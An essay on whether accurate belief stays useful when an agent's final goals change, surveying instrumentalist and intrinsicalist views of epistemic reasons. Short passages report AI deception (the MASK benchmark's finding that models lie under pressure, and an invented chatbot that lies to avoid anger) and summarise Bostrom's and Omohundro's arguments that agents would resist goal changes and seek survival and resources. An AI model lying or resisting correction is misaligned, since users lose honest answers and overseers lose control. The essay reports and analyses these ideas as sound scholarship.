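# Whether Accurate Belief Stays Useful When an Agent's Final Goals Change

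## What it means for accurate belief to survive a change of goals

Accurate beliefs help an agent get what it wants. If that is the agent's only reason to be accurate, a change in what it wants might take that reason away.

A woman grows apples for a living. She wants the largest crop she can get, so she tests her soil, logs every frost and compares each forecast with the night that followed. One spring she stops caring about apples and wants the land to go back to meadow. Her knowledge of the soil's acidity is still useful, because acidity affects which wildflowers will take, but her careful estimate of next autumn's cider price is not. Does she still have reason to keep her beliefs accurate?

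Whether accurate belief survives a change of goals depends on which beliefs are meant and on what "have reason" means. It may also depend on how the agent's goal came to change and whether she saw the change coming.

### Belief, accuracy and goals

A belief here is a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence and write as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) distinguishes credences from outright beliefs, which are all-or-nothing, such as thinking you switched off the gas. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, and a popular way to measure this is the quadratic score. A credence of p in a proposition incurs a penalty of (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. A grower who is 0.9 confident of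 frost incurs a penalty of 0.01 if frost comes and 0.81 if it doesn't. At 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way.

Under this score, nobody can expect to gain by adopting a credence other than the one their evidence supports. Suppose the grower's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in frost, but she is tempted to adopt another credence, x, perhaps because a higher one would motivate her to get up and light the heaters. Given her evidence, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x². This is smallest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 at x = 1. Philosophers call a score with this property strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* quotes a less formal version of the idea from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal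 the proportion of yellow toadstools that are.

The formula does not include the grower's goals, but they affect how much each proposition counts when she adds up her accuracy over many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility allows for this with weights, so that someone can care more about the constants of physics than about the number of blades of grass on her lawn. A change of goal can therefore change which beliefs she most wants to get right, but not what counts as getting one right.

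Writers use "rational" in two senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose definitions are collected in the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), ties epistemic rationality to evidence instead. For him, a person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and doesn't believe what her evidence makes improbable. These two definitions of epistemic rationality usually agree, but they can differ when the evidence is misleading. For example, a grower who trusts a thermometer that had always worked until it broke an hour ago is rational in Kelly's sense but wrong about the temperature, while her neighbour who guessed is right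 by luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. It gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that she believes contains gin but actually contains petrol. Given her belief, mixing the drink fits her intention. Yet on one leading theory, her reasons depend on her actual circumstances rather than her beliefs about them, so she has no reason to mix it. The example shows why a false belief can ruin a coherent plan.

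A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. An apple grower who gives up spraying because netting works better still wants apples. The question in this report arises only when a final goal changes. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, observes that people can mistake one of their instrumental values for a final one when the two reliably go together in ordinary circumstances. Someone who has always benefited from knowing the truth may sincerely think she wants it for its own sake, and may learn otherwise only when it stops benefiting her.

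A world model is an agent's information about what leads to what, including what its own actions would bring about. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among its uses, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A model trained only on observations can predict what comes next, but an agent that plans needs a model that also takes actions as input and predicts what each would lead to.

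In Zhu's notation, the next state of the world follows a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a, e), where s is the present state, a the action and e the environment. The task g appears in the reward, r_g(s, a), and in the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, but not in this distribution. So if g changes and everything else stays the same, a correct account of how the world responds to actions remains correct. The notation doesn't settle whether the agent will keep consulting that account, correcting it or spending resources to maintain it. Some goals also don't fit the scheme neatly. A man who wants his birthday party to surprise him has a belief-dependent goal, a final goal whose satisfaction depends partly on what he believes, and an accurate forecast of the evening would spoil the surprise.

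### Honest belief and honest speech

Here, "honest" will mostly describe how people form beliefs, though the word ordinarily describes what they say. A belief is honest if its holder formed it by following the evidence, without letting her wants influence the conclusion. When wants do influence the conclusion, psychologists and philosophers call it motivated reasoning.

A person can be honest in what they say but not in what they believe, or the reverse. Suppose the grower needs this year's blossom and has talked herself into thinking that tonight will be mild. When she tells her pickers so, she is saying what she thinks, but her belief is dishonest. Now suppose a dealer selling the orchard next door has counted his trees and found canker in a third of them. If he tells the buyer that every tree is sound, he is lying, even though his own belief about the trees is honest and accurate.

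*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between what a language model states, what it believes, and what is true. A model lies when it states something contrary to its belief and intends the hearer to accept it. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. The researchers first prompt the model with a motive to say something false. Because they can't observe its belief directly, they then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

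The benchmark cannot show whether a belief is honest in the sense used here. A model that had come to believe a convenient falsehood would state it both under pressure and in answer to the neutral questions. The benchmark would classify that model as honest and inaccurate, just like a model that had never encountered the fact.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives an invented example in which a clergyman in 1543 asks a chatbot, in Latin, whether Copernicus is right. One version of the chatbot privately thinks he probably is, but expects the clergyman to be angry and answers that heliocentrism is false. A second gives the same answer and believes it, because the Pope has said so and it looks no further. A third reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.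 The second chatbot is honest but fails to follow the evidence. Its error may come from deferring to a bad authority rather than from wishful thinking, so a false belief is not enough to show that a goal distorted it.

### Three ways a goal can change

Goal variety here means that an agent pursues many different goals in turn. For example, a household robot might fetch a glass, then clear a table, then look for a lost shoe. In Zhu's setting, the task stays fixed during an episode but may differ in the next, and the designer looks for a single policy that earns a high average reward across the range of tasks and environments. The robot needs knowledge that is useful for more than one task, whether we treat finding the shoe and fetching the glass as separate final goals or as means to a single final goal of doing whatever task it has.

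The apple grower, by contrast, had one goal for years until an unforeseen change replaced it, so she could not prepare. She acquired whatever she brings to her new goal in order to grow apples, and how much of it is useful for meadows is partly luck. A developer causes the same kind of change by retraining a warehouse-planning system to schedule hospital beds when nothing in its earlier training gave any sign of the switch.

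An agent that foresees a change in its goals can act on that knowledge before the change happens. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake, though she may not care much for children now. Bostrom argues that an agent would often have reason to resist such a change, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But resisting is only one option. Suppose the grower learns that by next year she will want every tree felled. She might try to keep her present goals. She might also leave her later self full and truthful records, or hide the letter about the government's felling grant.

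Many real cases fall in between. A twenty-year-old student can be fairly sure that her aims will change by forty without knowing how, so she expects a change but can't prepare for anything in particular. The three kinds are still worth distinguishing because they matter for accuracy at different times. Goal variety is present throughout the time the agent is acquiring its beliefs. An unforeseen change comes after the agent has formed them. A foreseen change gives the agent a reason to care now about what it will believe later.

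### Four questions

Whether accurate belief survives a change of goals can be a question about reasons, such as whether the grower still ought to believe what her evidence supports after she stops caring about the crop. Epistemic instrumentalists hold that people have reasons to believe what their evidence supports because doing so serves their ends, while intrinsicalists hold that the evidence supplies those reasons whatever their ends are. Watching what the grower does would not settle this, because people can have reasons they never notice. For example, the woman with the bottle of petrol has an excellent reason to put it down, even if she doesn't notice it.

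A separate question is whether accurate belief helps the agent achieve the goal she has now. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do, by her own goal, if she learns something before acting than if she acts without learning it. Bostrom notes that, in the standard model, information that will never affect one's decisions has no value. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, so an agent may do better with less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The animal's situation has changed, but we need not suppose that its goals have. The well-known claim that accurate belief is convergent concerns usefulness in this sense. Convergent here means useful for achieving most final goals, and therefore likely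 to be sought by agents that want very different things.

Another question is whether the agent would in fact keep her habit of checking forecasts. Habits can outlast their usefulness and can conflict with what a person most wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a smoker whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to light up. A habit of checking forecasts could persist in the same unreflective way, or it could lapse in someone who would have gained a good deal by keeping it.

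The last question is whether learning or natural selection produces accurate beliefs in the first place. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it stays within a fixed margin of the best possible performance over a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. One can recover an approximation of this model from the agent's behaviour, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or masters more complex goals. The result shows what competence at many goals requires. It does not show whether an agent that has the model ought to believe what its evidence supports, or whether it would keep the model if it had only a single narrow goal from then on.

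The answers can differ for the same person. The grower, a year into her meadow, still writes down the temperature every evening, because years of lost blossom taught her to get it right. The habit is almost no use for her present goal, since frost does not harm the meadow. The instrumentalist and the intrinsicalist disagree about whether she still has reason to believe the thermometer. Her brother, who manages the packing shed, is the reverse case. His goal has not changed in thirty years, and he would run the shed far better with an accurate view of his own abilities. But everyone who works for him has found it prudent to laugh at his jokes and praise his judgement, so he has learned to overrate himself.

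## Whether reasons to believe the truth depend on an agent's goals

Suppose a cider merchant whom the former apple grower has always found reliable tells her that next autumn's apple price will fall by a third. She would have wanted to know this when she grew apples, but now she has none to sell, and the price doesn't affect anything she wants. Most people would say that she still has a reason to believe him. Epistemic instrumentalists have trouble agreeing, because they think such reasons come from a person's goals.

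### From instrumentalism to dependence

Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called the theory of how people ought to form beliefs a branch of engineering. An engineer can tell you how to build a bridge if you want one, but you have no reason to follow her advice if you don't. If following the evidence is like following an engineer's advice, we can argue as follows:

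1. A person's reason to believe what her evidence supports is an instrumental reason.
2. She has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it serves an end she has.
3. Someone could have ends that accurate belief about a certain matter does not serve.
4. So that person would have no reason to believe what her evidence supports about that matter.

The opening claim is instrumentalism. Müller and Díaz (2025) explain in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* that it is attractive because means-end relations look scientifically respectable, and because one kind of reason might then cover both belief and action. The claim about instrumental reasons fits how people usually talk. In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, Sharadin (2016) gives the example of the Mets reaching the playoffs, which is a reason to buy tickets only for people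 who would get something out of seeing them play. To show that accuracy might fail to serve someone's ends, he imagines a woman whose friend has betrayed her. The truth would devastate her, and knowing it would advance none of her interests. A real woman would probably have some interest in knowing, since she may be about to lend the friend money, but the argument works as long as such a person is possible.

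To show that the grower loses a reason when one of her final goals changes, we must also assume that the old goal supplied the reason and that none of her other goals, old or new, supplies it too. The second assumption can easily be false. If her brother still buys fruit for the packing shed and she wants to warn him, she has a reason, unrelated to any crop of her own, to believe the merchant.

Even then, losing a reason to believe the merchant does not give her a reason to disbelieve him. If she no longer cares about the price, a false belief about it is no more useful to her than a true one. She would have a reason to believe something false only if it served one of her goals, such as peace of mind.

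### Truths that nobody wants

Thomas Kelly argued against instrumentalism in 2003 with examples from his own life. He doesn't care whether he has a true belief, a false belief or no belief about which hand Bertrand Russell wrote with, or about whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Yet if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he thinks he has strong reason to believe it. He also thinks this reason is no different from the one he would have had if he had looked for the evidence out of curiosity.

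Another of Kelly's examples is a film he has not yet seen, whose ending he deliberately avoids learning. If somebody blurts out the ending, he has reason to believe it, although he badly wanted not to know. Brössel and colleagues reply that such a person does want the truth about the ending and is merely trying to learn it in the most entertaining way. That seems right about most filmgoers, but it does not apply to Russell's handedness, which Kelly has no wish to learn at any time or in any way.

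The examples suggest that wanting to know affects which evidence a person has reason to look for, but not what she has reason to believe once she has it. In his 2024 chapter *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip says he has no significant reason to find out how many unicycles there are in Mexico City, but if someone confronts him with strong evidence that there are 5,327, he has strong reason to believe it. The grower used to keep her beliefs accurate largely by looking for evidence, and Kelly can agree that her reasons for looking may have disappeared when her goals changed. He and the instrumentalist disagree only about what she has reason to believe when evidence reaches her without her looking for it.

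Adam Leite answered Kelly in 2007 by separating what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. People have strong evidence for countless things that it would be pointless to form beliefs about, and nobody calls them irrational for not forming them. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has since similarly argued that evidence usually permits a belief without requiring it. Worsnip's example of a pointless belief is that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper. He accepts that you did nothing wrong by having no opinion about this until now. But once you are considering the question, failing to make up your mind counts as suspending judgement, which is a mistake if the evidence is decisive. The grower is in this position as soon as the merchant has spoken.

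Kelly replied to Leite that it sounds paradoxical to say that you have overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it true. Brössel and colleagues explain the paradox differently. In conversation we assume that people want the truth about whatever they are discussing, just as we assume that they mean to assert what is true, so we hear "reason to think" as "reason to think, if you want the truth". This explains why the sentence sounds paradoxical, but it doesn't settle whether the reason exists for someone who doesn't want the truth.

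Because the debate depends heavily on intuitions about these cases, Müller and Díaz surveyed non-philosophers. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a very reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that it is milk. Participants first said whether they accepted the description of the case, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Among those who accepted that Nancy had reliable information and no interest in or preference about the truth, average agreement that she ought to believe it was about 5.4 in one survey and 5.6 in another. So Kelly's judgement is not limited to philosophers. However, 109 of 189 participants in the first survey and 174 of 301 in the second rejected some part of the description, most often by saying that Nancy did prefer a true belief to a false one. Perhaps people find complete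 indifference hard to imagine, in which case their verdicts about it are weak evidence against instrumentalism.

Müller and Díaz also compared several possible explanations of the verdict. After controlling for the others, they found that only one statement predicted it, namely that the person *should* prefer to believe in line with the available information. They take this to support instrumentalists who appeal to the aims a person ought to have rather than the aims she has. But an intrinsicalist would also agree with the statement, and the statement is close in meaning to the verdict it is supposed to explain.

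### Sharadin's triad

Sharadin sets out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is universal, meaning that every agent has it.
- It is an instrumental reason.
- Instrumental reasons are never universal.

Intrinsicalists deny that the reason to believe the truth is instrumental. They hold that everyone has this reason, but they don't explain it by what people want, and often say it is a basic truth that evidence gives us reasons. Most instrumentalists have tried to show that this particular instrumental reason is universal. One way is to find an interest that every agent shares. Another is to argue, as Hilary Kornblith does, that true belief serves any interests whatever. Willoughby denies that claim in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*.

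Richard Foley's work suggests a candidate for the shared interest. He describes the basic epistemic goal as now believing what is true and now not believing what is false. If everyone had that goal about every subject, the grower could not lose it by giving up apples, and the merchant's testimony would always give her a reason. Sharadin objects that many people plainly don't have it. They want the truth about many things, but the proposal requires them to want it about everything, all the time. Kelly's indifference to Russell's handedness is a counterexample. An instrumentalist could insist that Kelly must have the goal, since otherwise the reason would not be universal, but then she is assuming what she set out to explain. Sharadin compares this to explaining why everybody has reason to be moral by claiming that everybody cares about the general happiness. Shakespeare's Iago doesn't care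 about it, and stipulating that he does would not change that.

Foley included the word "now" in his goal to exclude bargains. Worsnip imagines an angel who offers to make all your other beliefs true if you will believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone who wanted as many true beliefs as possible over her lifetime should accept, and might be wise to, but the belief would still be irrational. Foley's goal concerns only the present moment, so later rewards don't count. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) gives a case that this restriction doesn't exclude. Larry thinks he is infallible about some subject and has put his past mistakes out of his mind. He knows of studies in which people who think themselves infallible about the subject get far more of it right, and in which those who lose this confidence also abandon their other beliefs about it. His belief in his infallibility therefore helps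 him have many true beliefs right now. But it is still irrational, because he is ignoring evidence of his own mistakes. If so, even someone who wanted only truth could serve her goal by believing against the evidence.

Sharadin, himself an instrumentalist, solves the problem by denying that the reason to follow the evidence is universal. He thinks it is only very widespread. People want the truth about a great many things, and many other beliefs matter indirectly because errors spread, so almost everyone we meet has a reason to follow the evidence about almost anything we discuss. Exceptions are so rare in our experience that the reason can look universal. We also have a social motive for ignoring them. Drawing on Sinan Dogramaci, Sharadin suggests that we criticise each other's beliefs to coordinate on the same rules, so that we can rely on other people to find things out for us. This would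 be harder if people could excuse themselves by saying they weren't interested. He adds that when we seem to have found an exception, it is far more likely that we have missed one of the person's interests.

This explains well why someone might wrongly think that the reason is universal, but it doesn't explain the reason's apparent strength as well. Kelly claims that his reason to believe that Russell was left-handed is just as strong as if he had wanted to know. If the reason came from a remote connection to his interests, we would expect it to be correspondingly weak, and the grower's reason to believe the merchant should have faded as her interest in cider did. Sharadin would have to attribute that apparent strength to our habits of criticism as well.

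He is clear, however, that a change of goals can remove a reason to believe what the evidence supports, though only rarely and on particular matters. Other instrumentalists avoid this conclusion by denying that the end has to be one the person actually has. Steglich-Petersen, for instance, says that he might have a strong reason to find out whether his lawn repair kit harms the environment. On his view that reason is enough, whether or not he cares. Michelle Dyke suggested in 2020 that the relevant aims belong to the person's social group, so the grower would keep her reason even if she changed her mind about apples, but might lose it if her community stopped caring about the truth. On both views, the reason still depends on ends in some way, but a change in the person's own goals need not affect it.

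### Reasons that owe nothing to goals

Worsnip argues that reasons for belief work like reasons for other attitudes, such as fear or regret, and not like reasons for action, as instrumentalists want. Suppose a growling tiger is about to pounce, and tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack the fearful. Being afraid would serve none of your goals, but you have excellent reasons to be afraid, because the tiger is dangerous and fear is the fitting response to danger. In the same way, he argues, evidence that something is true helps to show that belief is fitting. On his view, a cider grower and a meadow keeper who hear the same testimony have the same reason to believe it, even if their goals differ.

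Instrumentalists may find this mysterious, since they can explain why evidence matters, whereas the intrinsicalist seems to take it as given. Worsnip replies that instrumentalists take something as given too, namely that you have a reason to hold a belief if it would further your goals. He doesn't see why that is any less mysterious than having a reason to believe what your evidence supports.

Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, raises a different difficulty for intrinsicalists. Following the evidence is useful in practice, and people have reasons to follow it. If those reasons have nothing to do with usefulness, the match between them and what is useful looks like an embarrassing coincidence. An intrinsicalist might reply that both have the same source, since evidence is a guide to truth, and true beliefs are both fitting and useful. This removes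 much of the coincidence, but it still takes as basic the claim that fittingness gives us reasons.

Another argument, which *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* adapts from Harvey Siegel, is that instrumentalism cannot account for all rational belief, even in someone who has the right goals. A grower who lights heaters to save her blossom acts rationally only if it is rational for her to believe that heaters prevent frost damage. If that belief were rational only as a means to some goal, it would have to be rational for her to believe that holding it served the goal, and the same would apply to that further belief, and so on without end. So she must have some belief that is rational simply because her evidence supports it.

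The regress starts only if a means has to look effective to the agent. An instrumentalist who thinks that reasons depend on the facts, as in the case of the bottle of petrol, can say that the grower has a reason to believe her heaters work if the belief will in fact serve her ends. But the instrumentalist must then accept that someone can have a reason to believe a lucky hunch.

### Whether belief aims at truth by its nature

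Some philosophers think the instrumentalist is wrong to treat accuracy as something we might or might not want from our beliefs. They argue that a state that had nothing to do with truth would not be a belief. According to David Velleman, to believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A child who pretends that a stick is a sword also accepts, in a sense, that it is a sword, but she doesn't correct herself when she notices the bark. The aim need not be a conscious intention, since a person's mind may regulate her beliefs for truth without her deciding that it should.

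Nishi Shah observes that someone deliberating about whether to believe that it is raining can answer only by asking whether it *is* raining. Shah explains this by saying that our concept of belief includes the idea that a correct belief is a true one. Ralph Wedgwood likewise takes it to be part of the nature of belief that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Neither account can require every belief to respond perfectly to evidence, because wishful thinking would then be impossible. A betrayed woman who persuades herself that her friend is loyal does believe it, even though her belief is incorrect.

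If some such account is right, changing an agent's goals can't change what it is for a belief to be correct. But it wouldn't follow that the grower has a reason to have correct beliefs. Chess has standards too, but as Sharadin points out, a player who is sick of the game and would welcome checkmate can dismiss the advice to castle. David Enoch makes a similar objection to philosophers who try to derive reasons for action from what it is to be an agent. He asks why we should be agents rather than "shmagents", creatures much like agents but without the aim these philosophers attribute to agents. In the same way, the betrayed woman can ask why she should have a *belief* about her friend rather than a more comforting state that resembles belief but doesn't aim at truth.

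One answer is that an agent has no choice but to form beliefs. People who notice strong evidence usually just find themselves believing, and nobody can get through a day only pretending to believe things. But a prisoner whose guard makes him play chess cannot escape the rules either, and that alone gives him no reason to try to win. So the constitutive aim of belief makes the standard independent of an agent's goals, but we still have to ask why she should have beliefs about the matter.

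Worsnip's disagreement with J. Adam Carter shows what would close that gap. Carter agrees that belief aims at truth, and he thinks this lets us judge a belief as good of its kind, as we might judge a basketball shot. But a shot can be good even if the player had no reason to take it. Worsnip answers that a proposition can deserve belief, whereas a basketball does not deserve to be shot. If propositions can deserve belief, the standard does give us a reason to believe the truth, but that claim is intrinsicalism, so anyone who doubts intrinsicalism will doubt it too.

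### Losing the reason without losing the habit

When the merchant gives his news, the grower will almost certainly believe him. An instrumentalist can accept this fact about her dispositions while denying that she has a reason to believe him. Worsnip thinks her disposition is still some evidence that she has one. Many philosophers hold that considerations can give us reasons only if they can move us, and evidence moves even people who have no relevant goal. Worsnip argues that it would be odd if a goal made evidence a reason but played no part in how evidence persuades us. This argument is not decisive, since a person can respond automatically to something without having a reason to, as when the grower still writes down the temperature every evening.

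A belief can also be irrational by the standard of evidence even if its holder has no reason to avoid it. Brössel and colleagues describe a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but loves her so much that believing her faithful serves his goals best whether or not she is. If he manages to believe it, they call his belief epistemically irrational but "de facto" rational, meaning rational given the goals he actually has. They compare this to financial rationality. Buying a lottery ticket can be a good or bad way to make money whether or not you want money, and a man who gives his savings away may be financially irrational without making any mistake. Similarly, they say, evidence gives a reason to believe something *given* the goal of truth, and this is so even for someone who doesn't have that goal. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work, Patrick Bondy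 thinks that the rationality of a belief does not depend on anybody's goals, and treats whether we ought to have the belief as a separate question.

Worsnip calls a proposal of this kind perhaps the best version of instrumentalism, but he thinks it gives the judgement of irrationality too little force. We could just as easily define what someone "counter-epistemically" ought to believe if she wanted to believe only falsehoods. Nobody would criticise the husband for failing to meet that standard. If the ordinary standard has no more authority over him, it is hard to see why anyone should criticise him for ignoring the evidence. Brössel and colleagues can reply that truth is the goal people normally have, which explains why we use the ordinary standard but not why the husband should care about it.

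Often, though, we also blame people for beliefs that fall short. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that people sometimes deserve blame for how they form their beliefs, and that this is a problem for most instrumentalists, who derive a person's reasons from her own goals. Suppose the grower's brother dismisses the packing shed's accounts because they upset him, and his staff lose their jobs. They would still blame him if he proved that the truth had served none of his goals. An instrumentalist could say that they blame him for neglecting his duty to them. That is plausible here because other people depended on what he believed, but there is no such duty if the grower dismisses the news about cider.

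## Whether accurate belief is useful for almost any goal

If accurate belief helps with almost any goal, an agent whose goals change should rarely be left without a reason to be accurate, even if instrumentalists are right that such reasons come from her goals. If the apple grower came to want a meadow instead of an orchard, she would lose her old reason to know her soil but gain a new one. Philosophers of belief have argued that truth is useful in this general way. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued, largely separately, that almost any intelligent machine would want to think better.

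### Truth as a primary good

In 1993 Robert Nozick suggested that truth is rather like a primary good, because it is useful for "almost all" purposes. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things people would want whatever else they wanted, such as income and basic liberties. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024) explains that Rawls had in mind people who can revise their goals as well as pursue them. Rawls asked what principles of justice these people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own goals.

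Someone whose goals change without warning is in much the same position as someone who steps out from behind the veil of ignorance. Savings are useful to her because she can spend them on wildflower seed as easily as on apple trees. Knowledge is less flexible, since she can't exchange what she knows about cider prices for an equal amount of knowledge about orchids.

Hilary Kornblith goes further than Nozick and argues that accurate belief is useful for any goal, not just almost any. Whatever we care about, he says, we have to weigh costs and benefits to get it. To choose between two toasters, we must work out what would follow from buying each, assign values to the results, and do some arithmetic. If our beliefs are true at every step, we find out which toaster serves our interests better, whatever those interests are. A cook and a stage designer who needs a prop would care about different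 features, but both would need accurate beliefs about those features.

Sharadin accepts that every goal makes some truths useful. If you want something salty and can eat only one of two snacks, it helps to know which one is salty. But it doesn't follow that every truth is useful for some goal you have. The grower can be confident that some truths will be worth knowing whatever she comes to want, but they may not be the ones she already knows.

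### Truths that seem to have no use

Mark Schroeder considered a way to close this gap in 2007, though Sharadin says he didn't quite endorse it. On Sharadin's reading, beliefs depend on one another, so a false belief about something useless can lead to another false belief, and that one to another, until one affects something the person wants. Schroeder thought this required only a weak assumption about how people form beliefs.

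Sharadin thinks the assumption is strong and probably false. He imagines waking up believing, on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's twenty-second birthday, when it didn't. He wants coffee, so he needs to be right about filters, money and which coffee shops are open. A few minutes later he mentions the rain to a colleague, who shows him irrefutable evidence against it, and he gives up the belief. He can't find any goal of his that would have gone better if he had been right about Paris during those few minutes.

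In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) takes Schroeder's point to be about the future instead. You probably don't care what the state beverage of Delaware is, but one day it might be the million-dollar question on a quiz show. This reading fits unforeseen changes of goal, since a person who doesn't know what she will want can't rule out needing any particular fact. But the mere possibility that a truth will help is not enough, because a falsehood might help too. The quizmaster's card might have the wrong answer on it, and then the truth would lose you the money. Schroeder needs truths to be more likely to help than falsehoods, which seems right for most subjects.

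The chance may also be tiny. If you have one chance in a billion of being asked the Delaware question, a million-dollar prize makes the answer worth a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify looking it up. Willoughby replies that following the evidence usually takes very little effort, and that ignoring it can take more. He invites his readers to try believing that they are not reading. This is a good reply if a friend has just told you the answer, but it gives you no reason to go and find out, and it leaves you only an extremely weak reason to believe your friend. Sharadin's belief about Paris seems plainly irrational, and a tiny chance of winning a prize before his colleague arrived would not explain why.

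### Goals embedded in other goals

Willoughby compares following the evidence to being healthy, rather than trying to show that every truth is useful. Some people want health for its own sake, but health also helps with a career, a marriage, or bowling leg-spin, so people have reason to look after it even if they never think about it. He calls health an *embedded goal*, meaning one whose achievement promotes a variety of other goals. People can have embedded goals they have never heard of. A child trying to win his first game of chess has the embedded goal of castling, because castling would help him win, even if nobody has told him it is allowed.

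Embedded goals can survive changes in what someone wants because many different goals require them. If you feel like a walk, you have a reason to put on sunscreen, but only until the mood passes. Walking is good for your health, and your health is good for most of your projects, whatever your mood. Willoughby thinks that following the evidence is among our most deeply embedded goals, and that even aliens would have it if they had various goals and used beliefs to guide their behaviour.

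On this view the grower has lost only one of many goals that made accuracy useful. She still wants her neighbours to trust her word and take her seriously. She also has a reason to keep following evidence, since someone who often ignores it may be unable to follow it when a lot is at stake. Willoughby would probably add that the cider merchant would be hurt if she refused to believe him, and that few people are good enough liars to hide their disbelief.

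These are real reasons, but they support a general habit of following evidence better than they support any particular belief. Suppose the grower is alone when she reads in a newspaper that apple prices have fallen, and she will never mention it to anyone. Nobody will be offended if she dismisses the report, and one lapse is unlikely to ruin her habit. Willoughby can still say that believing the report does her no harm and might turn out to be useful, but this is the same reason Schroeder gives, and it is just as weak.

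Willoughby accepts that there are exceptions. He imagines a man whose only goal is to believe that a character survived the finale of his favourite television series, and says this man has no reason to follow the evidence that the character died. Many philosophers disagree, and Willoughby, like Sharadin, thinks they are overextending a good rule of thumb. Perhaps nobody so single-minded has ever existed. But a machine might have only one final goal, and if that goal changed, it would have no other final goals left in place, whereas the grower did. If the goal were complicated enough to need many different steps, those steps could still depend on accurate beliefs.

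### Why truth and not a substitute

Stephen Stich raised a different problem in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). A belief is a state of someone's brain, and it counts as true or false only because we pair it with some condition in the world. We could pair the same brain states with different conditions, and call a belief true* if its new condition holds. Stich saw no reason to assume that true beliefs would serve our goals better than true* ones.

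Suppose the grower lights her heaters whenever she believes there will be frost. Her belief is true if the temperature falls to 0°C, and let us say it is true* if the temperature falls to −2°C, which is cold enough to damage open blossom. True* beliefs would serve her better, because on a night when the temperature falls only to −1°C, a true belief would make her waste fuel.

The obvious reply is that she could simply have a true belief about whether the temperature will reach −2°C. Kornblith's argument suggests another reply, which is that she needs the truth to discover that true* beliefs serve her better. She has to compare what happens to her blossom and her fuel bills with each kind of belief, and she needs true beliefs about both. Stich could ask why true* beliefs about the blossom and the bills wouldn't be enough.

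A change of goal gives her a better reason to prefer the truth. The true* belief is useful because somebody chose −2°C to suit apple blossom. When she turns to wildflowers, she can't use it to learn about plants that die at −5°C, but she could use a record of the actual temperatures. A substitute designed for one goal is likely to stop being useful when the goal changes. This doesn't fully answer Stich, since a substitute might differ from truth only about matters that will never affect anything anyone wants. That substitute would be as useful as truth for every goal. But someone whose beliefs met that standard would be accurate about everything she would ever need to know.

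### The parallel argument about artificial agents

In his 2024 paper, Sharadin groups Rawls and the epistemic instrumentalists with Nick Bostrom, because they all try to say what agents have reason to do without saying much about what the agents want. Bostrom holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, we can't infer what a very intelligent machine would want from its intelligence. But Bostrom in 2012 and Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) thought we could still predict some of the means it would use. Both expected it to try to survive, keep its goals, acquire resources and improve itself.

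Bostrom's list of convergent means includes cognitive enhancement. A machine that reasons better is more likely to succeed, whether its goal is to make paperclips or to calculate the digits of pi. Accurate belief is only part of cognitive enhancement, since a machine could also think faster without correcting any of its beliefs.

Bostrom claims that accurate belief is useful for a wide range of goals and situations, but not for all of them. His exceptions include knowledge that is useless or takes too many resources to acquire, as it does for a sea squirt once it has settled in one place. An agent that saves resources by forgoing such knowledge may serve its present goal very well but be badly prepared for a different one.

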